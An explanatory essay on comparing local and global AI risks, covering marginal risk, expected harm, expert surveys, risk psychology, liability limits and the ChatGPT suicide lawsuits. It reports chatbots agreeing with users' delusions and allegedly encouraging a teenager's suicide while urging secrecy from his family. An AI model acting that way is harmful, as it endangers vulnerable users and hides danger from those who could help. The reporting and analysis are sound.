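# How individuals and organisations weigh local and global AI risks

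## What local and global AI risks are, and how they can be compared

The people who build, sell and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have limited time and money to prevent harms that differ widely. A chatbot might worsen a user's mental illness, perhaps by repeatedly agreeing with his delusions, a pattern informally called "AI psychosis". A language model might also make it slightly more likely that a terrorist succeeds in building a biological weapon and kills a great many people. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, classes the chatbot's effect as an accident risk, meaning harm from a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, and the weapon as a misuse risk. The chatbot case involves an identifiable patient, chat log and company. The attack may never happen, and if it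 does, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model made any difference.

The chatbot poses a local risk, which is a possible harm that is near in time, affects identifiable people or places, and can be traced to one system or company. The weapon poses a global risk, which is a possible harm that affects very many people, is distant in time, or arises from many actors together. The most extreme global risk is worldwide catastrophe. Global risks are a much more varied group than local ones, because a harm must meet all three conditions in the first definition to count as local but only one in the second to count as global.

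*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes another common way to divide AI risks, by source and impact, into malicious use, system malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories do not correspond to local and global risks, since a malfunction can injure one person or shut down a power grid.

### Four dimensions that come apart

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that people used the earlier labels "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a spectrum, and confusing them led people to argue about different questions. For instance, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey evidence that experts did not expect it soon, though Bostrom's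 argument did not depend on when it would arrive.

"Local" and "global" can be confusing in the same way, so it helps to consider separately how many people a harm reaches, how long it takes to arrive, how well anyone could trace it to a particular system afterwards, and how many actors contribute to it. The entries below are rough, and individual cases will differ.

| Harm | People | Time | Traceability | Contributing actors |
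|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot worsens one user's illness | One, and those close to them | Days to months | Good, through chat logs | Usually one company |
| Model helps with a biological attack | Up to millions | Unknown, perhaps never | Poor | Attacker, developer, suppliers |
| Job loss from automation | Very many | Already present, builds over years | Poor for any single job | Many developers and employers |
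| False information | Very many | Already present | Good for one item, poor for the overall effect | Many |
| Cyberattack through widely used software | One firm, or the whole world | Hours or days | Often good | Few |
| Small harm repeated across a billion users | Very many | Already present | Good for each case, if anyone looks | One company |

Job loss and false information are global risks that are diffuse and already here, so anyone who takes "global" to mean "in the future" will misclassify them. A cyberattack looks local because it is sudden and can be clearly traced to one system, but it may reach every country.

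The last row follows from arithmetic. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, a company with ten thousand users will probably never see a case, while a company with a billion users will cause about a thousand a year. Each of those cases is a local harm to an identifiable person, and together they meet the definition of a global harm.

Time and the number of actors also vary independently. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses a grid from Louis Pauly that sorts risks by complexity and by the time available for a response. In this grid, a nuclear accident is a fairly simple risk with effects that last for decades, while a financial crisis is a complex one that demands immediate action. Even when one known system harms one person, it can be unclear which country's law applies. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American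 developer of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. Liability can also be unclear. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta and the chatbot gives a patient bad advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled.

Some philosophers think the boundary does more harm than good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that many catastrophic risks are scaled-up versions of social harms that researchers already study, and that a language model's hate speech and bomb-making instructions both come from the text it learned from. They would rank safety work by how much harm of any kind it can be expected to prevent. The point about shared causes is a good one, but harms with the same cause can still differ in how easy they are to correct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier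 Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that an irreversible or very large harm leaves little opportunity to learn by trial and error. For example, a company can fix a chatbot after the first bad cases, but it cannot count on a second attempt after a pandemic.

### Marginal and total risk

People easily confuse the distinction between marginal and total risk with the one between local and global risk, because both contrast something small with something large. Total risk is the chance of a harm from all developers and users together. Marginal risk is the amount by which one actor's decision changes that total, given what the others do. A company's marginal risk can concern a global harm, as when it releases one more model that could help someone build a weapon.

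Marginal risk is usually the easier of the two to measure, according to Williams and colleagues, because a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. But it requires a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then works out how much the models add. This suits cyberattacks, which happened before AI, but works less well for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, which have no earlier record. The choice of baseline can also change the answer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline limited to 2023 technology with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Measured against the second, each new model may seem to add little risk even as the total keeps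 rising.

Marginal risks also do not add up to the total risk. A commenter under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked through a deliberately crude example. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that its AI is unsafe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. Each developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two, and could truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the three contributions together account for less than 9 points of the total.

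The same puzzle arises in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has breathed the dust at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine made the difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable. The error can also run the other way. Two models with different strengths may allow an attacker to do what neither allows alone, in which case studying each model in isolation will understate the risk they add together.

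### Expected harm and its limits

Comparing local and global AI risks requires a common scale. Analysts usually use expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. When several outcomes are possible, they multiply the probability of each (p) by its harm (h) and add the results: p₁h₁ + p₂h₂, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) dates the use of "risk" to mean expected harm to an influential 1975 reactor safety study, and calls it the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, applies this definition to AI and specifies a time period, without which the probabilities would mean little.

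The chatbot and the weapon can carry the same expected number of deaths. In an invented example, the thousand people a year whom the billion-user chatbot harms all die. If a new model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in ten thousand, it also adds a thousand expected deaths a year.

Researchers could roughly check the chatbot estimate of 1,000 deaths against health records and chat logs. The weapon estimate, also 1,000, is harder to check because it depends almost entirely on one extreme outcome that nobody has observed. If the true increase in the probability of that outcome is one in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to 100; if it is one in 1,000, they rise to 10,000. The weapon would then matter a tenth as much as the chatbot or ten times as much, and evidence may not settle which. The assumed death toll is just as open to dispute.

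Decision theorists distinguish decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are known, from decisions "under uncertainty", where they are unknown or only partly known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly every real decision is, strictly speaking, made under uncertainty, and treating the probabilities as known is a simplification. This is safer for a machine part with a long service record than for a new kind of AI model.

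Estimates of very small probabilities can be badly wrong if the argument behind them has a flaw. If three safety valves each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, multiplication gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail. But if they stand in the same factory hall, one fire can destroy them all, and if the chance of such a fire is one in a hundred thousand, the estimate was too low by a factor of ten thousand. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general point that an expert's figure is really the probability of the disaster given that the expert's argument is sound. When the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the figure, the figure is suspect. The disaster may still be unlikely, but a tiny estimate isn't enough on its own to dismiss the risk.

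People still have to estimate these risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that rough expert judgement is all there is when doing nothing is one of the options. One objection is that almost any action could then be ruled out by imagining a large enough catastrophe, however improbable. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be so, but the reply is only as reliable as the expert ratings of AI risks behind it.

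The comparison also depends on when the harm falls. Discounting means counting a later harm for less than the same harm today, usually by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a death today. At 1% it counts for more than a third, and at zero it counts in full. Two analysts who agree on every probability but use different discount rates can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a slow global harm, while their results for the chatbot hardly differ. One reason to discount money is that it could earn a return in the meantime, but it is much less clear that such reasons apply to lives. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, objects that discounting takes for granted an answer to ethical questions such as the rights of future generations.

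### When the weight departs from expected harm

The weight of a harm is how much it counts in a decision, and it often differs from the expected harm. Sometimes the difference is a mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example in which heart attacks and shark attacks each become 5% deadlier. Heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths, but someone who compares only the percentages will give the two increases equal weight.

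In other cases, the decision-maker has correctly calculated what is in their own interest. A company may bear only a small part of a harm it causes, and the part that falls on other people is an externality. The company may therefore give more weight to a harm with an identifiable victim who can sue than to an equal expected harm to unidentified people.

The departure can also be a defensible moral choice. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, notes that societal risks tend to be imposed on people, while individual risks are more often chosen. One can reasonably hold that an imposed risk needs a stronger justification, that a company owes more to a person it is already talking to than to people it will never meet, or that an irreversible harm deserves extra caution. These views do not all favour the same side. A company that spends heavily on the chatbot and little on the weapon might be acting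 on any of the three, and we couldn't tell which from its budget alone.

### Who decides, and what

Three groups make most of the decisions, and they have quite different options. Staff at AI companies choose what to work on and what to look for. They also choose whether to report a worry, keep raising it against a manager's wishes, or leave. Few of them can stop a release alone, so they mostly influence other people's decisions.

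Firms decide whether to deploy a model, delay it, restrict who may use it, or add protections first. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) doubt that cost-benefit analysis, the standard tool for such choices, works well here, because it handles high uncertainty and hard-to-measure harms poorly. Several developers have instead set out some of these decisions in advance in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) want companies to base such responses on categories of expected harm that they fix in advance.

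The frameworks lean towards global risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they usually cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, and a minority add harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale. The weapon therefore clearly falls within these frameworks, while a user's worsening illness is, in most companies, more likely to come under another policy.

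Legislators and regulators decide which harms create a legal duty, who bears it, and how much evidence they need before they intervene. They sometimes set legal thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. They are also better placed than a firm to act on total risk, because a firm that holds back removes only the risk it would have added, whereas a government can bind every developer in its territory. But a government's authority ends at its border, and Tran argues that the gravest AI harms would be more than any single state could handle.

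## How people judge the two kinds of risk

For most global risks, including the weapon, the probability has to come from someone's judgement, and the estimate depends heavily on who is asked and how.

### What experts estimate

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. It covered 24 types of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

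For each type, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

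According to the average estimates, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if nothing changes. The highest estimate is for "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
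|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misaligned with human goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts, and no risk fell below 5%.

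These numbers are alarming, but the definition of catastrophe is broad. A harm that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so the 12.8% for false information is not a 12.8% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. The figures also can't be added together, because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could belong in both of the top two rows. The study did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

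The experts' severity scores need similar care. Saeri and colleagues numbered the five severity levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, and the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. But the difference in harm between levels is far larger than one point suggests. "Substantial" harm meant fewer than a hundred casualties, while "severe" harm went up to a million deaths. Suppose one risk has an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe, and another has a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 40% chance of severe harm. Both average 3.4. If the catastrophe kills a million people, the first risk carries about 200,000 expected deaths. If the severe harm kills a thousand, the second carries about 400, plus a few dozen at most from the lower level. The probabilities of each level are therefore a better basis for comparing expected harm than the averages.

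The choice of experts may also have affected the ratings. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. People may specialise in a risk because it worries them. Some nominated themselves for the study, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments used a threshold of around 800 million deaths, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the forecasters and how much from the threshold.

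### Greatest worry and highest probability

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all this. The survey team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a single open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, who read and sorted most of the answers, describes the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Of 3,718 answers, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction. That share was about the same in universities and companies.

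Karanam separately counted the 4.0% who mentioned the alignment and control of AI, some of whom may have had the same fear in mind. The percentages in her full table add up to about 137%, so some answers must have counted under more than one heading. The share who mentioned either topic is therefore between 4.0% and 7.4%, which is still small.

Karanam concludes that researchers care more about immediate, socially grounded problems than headlines about extinction suggest. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they care mostly about local risks, because misinformation and job loss are both global risks. Malicious use could mean a single fraud or a biological attack, and Karanam notes that few respondents said which uses they had in mind.

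The two surveys also measure different things. One records respondents' greatest worry, and the other records how probable they think extinction is. Suppose a hundred researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to flood the internet with false information. They might all name false information as their greatest worry, and none would name extinction, yet they could all put the chance of extinction at 5% without contradicting themselves.

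Something like this may be happening among real researchers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an older survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That estimate is compatible with the UCL survey, in which only 3.4% of researchers named the risk first, though the comparison is loose because the two surveys questioned different people at different times.

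The Delphi panel gives a closer comparison, because Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to pick the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Both also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, probably the category closest to the chatbot case, ranked eighth as a concern and only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have come to mind more easily, or that experts cared about things the severity scale left out. The groups answering the two questions also differed slightly, because experts could pick any risk as a concern but rated the severity of only those they knew.

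The answers to these two questions are not enough for a company to decide where to spend its next million dollars. The decision also depends on how much harm the money would prevent, and the Delphi study did not cover which precautions work or what they cost.

### Large numbers and small reactions

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people might give large, diffuse harms less weight than their expected size justifies. Most of the evidence comes from charity appeals and environmental surveys, and some of it has held up badly.

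One proposed reason is insensitivity to scale, where people react to the kind of harm but barely to its amount. In the classic example, from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked visitors to two shopping malls what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating waterfowl were dying. Three groups were told that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in every group. The average amount offered per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

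Exxon commissioned the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it expected the authorities to use similar surveys to calculate the damages it owed. It therefore stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable, although Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had put no pressure on them. The answers varied widely within each group, and each group had fewer than 300 usable responses. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that the groups would have had to be at least twice as large for the differences they saw to be statistically significant. Even if real, a difference of $8 or $10 would be a tiny response to a hundredfold increase in birds. People may also have treated the question as a request to support a good cause and named the sum they would normally give. If so, their answers are weak evidence of how they value birds.

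In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Most agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity and then allowed it to recover. This could reflect insensitivity to scale or a considered moral view. The two might kill a similar number of living people and differ mainly in whether future generations exist. Someone who understands the numbers but gives little weight to people who don't yet exist will see less difference between the two disasters.

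*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* tried to make the scale of extinction more obvious. It asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. If people overlook scale, this comparison should make extinction look far worse and raise its priority, but it didn't change how participants prioritised extinction.

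None of these experiments concerned AI. The closest evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who asked Americans to rate how significant various outcomes would be if they occurred. Participants gave existential risks about the same score as immediate ones such as bias and job losses. The similar scores could reflect insensitivity to the scale of harm, but they could also reflect the maximum rating of 10, which left anyone who gave mass unemployment a 9 little room to show that extinction was worse.

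### Identifiable victims

A second proposed reason is the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to help a specific person more readily than people who appear only as statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa and gave an average of $1.17. Others saw a photograph of a little girl, read a short description of her, and gave an average of $2.83.

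Small and colleagues also told half the participants about the effect before asking for money. Those who then saw the girl gave only $1.36, less than participants who hadn't been told, while those who read the statistics gave $1.26, hardly more than their untold counterparts. If the same thing happened in an AI company, a training course on this bias could reduce the effort staff put into helping the chatbot's users without increasing the effort they put into preventing attacks.

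An explanation based on the proportion of a group that is harmed would also fit AI quite well. Small and colleagues describe earlier findings that ten deaths in a community of 200 cause much more concern than ten deaths in a population of millions. A single named victim is an extreme case, because she is one out of one. The chatbot's patient would also be one out of one, while the thousand people it harms each year would be one in a million of its users.

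But the original finding is in doubt. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of attempts to repeat published experiments, lists one attempt to repeat this study, by Maier and colleagues, which failed. The estimated effect was zero to three decimal places, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.003, so identifying the victim explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the outcome. An earlier paper, *The elusive power of the individual victim*, also found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

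Some results suggest that a weaker version of the effect may still hold. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or description of a child made people feel more emotion but did not make them more willing to donate. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a good mood showed no such preference. This dependence on mood might explain why results vary so much, but it also makes the effect a poor basis for predicting what a safety team will do.

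These experiments all concern private donations, and their finding is doubtful. Using it to explain why companies attend to the chatbot's users is therefore an extrapolation, although the idea has been popular in discussions of risk for decades. Companies could give users the same attention because they fear a lawsuit or bad press, without feeling any sympathy.

### Distance and delay

People may also give less weight to a harm because it feels remote. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance, and it can involve time, place, likelihood, or how different the victims seem from oneself. To a company's staff, a user's breakdown last week in the city where they work feels close in all these ways, while an attack by an unknown person in an unknown year feels remote. The usual explanation is that people think of remote events in general terms and of close ones in concrete detail,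 which is more likely to move them to act.

If that is right, making a distant risk more concrete should increase its weight. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two studies in which participants worked with an AI system to write personal stories about long-term policy risks. The stories made both risks they covered feel closer, even to people with an unfavourable view of AI. The effect on participants' attitudes was less dependable. People can evidently feel that a risk is close without wanting to do something about it, and even when they do want action, a company or legislature would still have to decide to take it. Using this result to explain how safety teams set priorities would be a further extrapolation.

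Delay could matter even to someone who can picture the harm clearly. The previous section described analysts discounting later harms at a fixed yearly rate, but ordinary impatience often follows a different pattern. Someone might choose $100 today over $110 in a month, yet choose $110 in thirteen months over $100 in twelve. The extra wait is one month in both cases, so no fixed rate can explain both choices. The formula A/(1 + kt) can, where A is the amount, t is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 0.2 per month, $110 in a month is worth about $92 today, which is less than $100. But $110 in thirteen months is worth about $30.60 today, slightly more than $100 in twelve months, which is worth about $29.40.

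The choice of discounting pattern greatly affects how much weight people give to the harms in the Delphi estimates, which look only five years ahead. At a fixed 3% a year, a harm five years away keeps 86% of its weight, so an analyst who believed the experts would have little reason to ignore it because of the delay. With the impatient formula above, it would keep less than 8%. A manager with that kind of impatience might sincerely plan to fund protections against biological attacks next year, then postpone them again when next year came. This too is extrapolated from choices about money, and people may be more patient about other people's lives than about their own money.

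### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think there is an opposite bias, in which dramatic stories about the end of humanity draw attention from harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." A UK House of Lords committee was milder. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

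The same paper also argues that wealthy groups in the global North, by focusing on extinction, try to reduce future suffering while overlooking people who are suffering now. It points to misinformation campaigns that took place in Kenya before large language models existed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms harder to see.

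*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. According to this argument, talk of extinction leads to effects such as more hype and investment in AI and a more prominent role for technology executives, and these draw attention from present harm. The paper gives reasons to doubt several of the steps. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, in which case the fear did not cause the investment. More investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms, and companies' own statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present problems.

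Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of the argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how significant it would be.

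The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, whereas they should have fallen if concern were a fixed quantity. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance.

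One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests some striking results will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance. In the third experiment the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect among those participants was between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. But the second experiment differed in that half its participants were British and each rated only one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

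People in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the study, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers care noticeably less about present harm. But "automatically" is a sensible qualification, because the experiments don't show what years of such coverage would do, and the responses are now more than two years old.

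They also do not test local against global risk, because the immediate harms included misinformation and job losses, which are both global. A study of whether concern about the weapon distracts people from the risk to the chatbot's patient would need to ask them about that risk.

A survey participant can rate one harm higher without rating another lower. But a company with twenty safety researchers that cannot hire more has to take five off chatbot harms to put five more on biological weapons, even if its managers are as worried about chatbots as before. A legislature also has to divide limited committee time. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

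To find out whether concern about extinction draws resources away from present harms, researchers would have to track funding, staffing and legislation over several years, and compare organisations where extinction became a major topic with similar ones where it did not. Total spending on AI safety might grow fast enough for both kinds of work to expand, so a smaller share for present harms would not necessarily mean less work on them. If the comparison started around the release of ChatGPT, researchers would also have to account for the possibility that investment, present harms and fears of extinction may all have grown for the same reason.

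## Which harms a company pays for

A company with twenty safety researchers might put most of them on chatbot harms because those harms cost the company money, while other harms fall mainly on people outside it. This reason has little to do with sympathy or with anyone's estimate of the risks.

### How a harm becomes a cost

If a chatbot's bad advice does $100 million of damage and its developer pays $80 million of that, the remaining $20 million is an externality, because it falls on other people. A company that cares only about profit will ignore the $20 million, and so will spend too little on prevention.

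A company pays for a harm only if somebody notices it, traces it to the company's system, and then sues successfully or takes their business elsewhere. If they sue, the company must also have enough money to pay. Each step excludes part of the harm, and the remaining fractions multiply. If victims notice half of the damage, trace half of that, sue over a fifth of what they trace, and win half of what they sue for, the company pays for 2.5% of the damage.

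Harms spread across many people usually don't lead to legal claims against a company. If false information from a chatbot costs a million people $50 each, the total is $50 million, but few of them will notice and nobody will hire a lawyer over $50. People who lose their jobs to automation do notice, but they can rarely tell which developer's model was responsible, and losing work to a better machine doesn't usually give them a right to sue its maker.

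The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes evidence about AI risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Individual cases of scams and blackmail using AI-generated content are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Without that data, a court can deal with a single documented scam but can't make a developer pay for the total harm.

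A company may also never pay for a harm if the lawsuits come long afterwards. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when a company responsible for the exposure might no longer exist.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it does not pay in full for very large harms. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If it owns *w* and does harm *h*, a court can take only the smaller of the two, so any harm beyond *w* costs the company nothing more.

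In this invented example, one company faces two possible harms over the same period. Harm A comes from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and Harm B is an attack that the company's model makes possible.

| | Harm A: chatbot advice | Harm B: attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $500 million | $5 trillion |
| Expected harm to society | $100 million | $5 billion |
| What the company would pay | 80% of the damage | At most $50 billion, with a one in two chance of being liable |
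| Expected cost to the company | $80 million | $25 million |

The attack carries fifty times the expected harm of the chatbot advice, but less than a third of the expected cost to the company. A precaution that halved the probability of the attack would save society $2.5 billion in expectation, but would save the company only $12.5 million. If it cost $20 million, a company that cared only about its own costs would not buy it.

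Changing one assumption at a time shows what the order depends on.

| Change | Expected cost of A to the company | Expected cost of B to the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $25 million |
| The attack does ten times as much damage | $80 million | $25 million |
| Courts are certain to hold the company liable for the attack | $80 million | $50 million |
| The attack has a 0.4% probability | $80 million | $100 million |
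| The company can pay $200 billion | $80 million | $100 million |
| The company pays for only 20% of the chatbot harm | $20 million | $25 million |

The order reverses if the attack's probability rises above 0.32%, if the company can pay more than $160 billion, or if it pays for less than a quarter of the chatbot harm. Making the attack more destructive has no effect. Even a company that could pay $200 billion would pay for only 2% of the attack's expected harm.

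AI companies differ greatly in how much they could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. Trout used figures from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger now, so such a bill is less likely to ruin them.

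He had argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, and this exercise changed his mind. But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, and a catastrophe could cost far more. If a court valued each life at only $1 million, the bill for an attack that killed ten million people would be $10 trillion, which no company could pay.

Trout cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that judgment-proof companies take less care, as the original theory predicts. There is also an argument that low assets can encourage care. A company that expects an accident to bankrupt it may as well spend money on safety, because the victims would otherwise get that money. Trout points out that this matters little for rare disasters, where the company will probably keep the money if it doesn't spend it.

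### The chatbot lawsuits

Harm to a chatbot's users can pass the early steps unusually well because the product keeps a record, and few victims of false information or automation could produce comparable evidence. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at 16. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. Their claims include defective design, negligence and failure to warn. They rely on his chat logs and on OpenAI's own monitoring, which they say flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence.

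Even so, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blamed Adam's improper use of the product, noted that its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide, and claimed that he had first had suicidal thoughts years before using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a late-2026 overview of the lawsuits, gives both sides' positions in the Raine case but no verdict or settlement.

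By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some concern victims who were not the chatbot's users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and representatives of both estates sued. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the case for Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the state case over his mother's death, as Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

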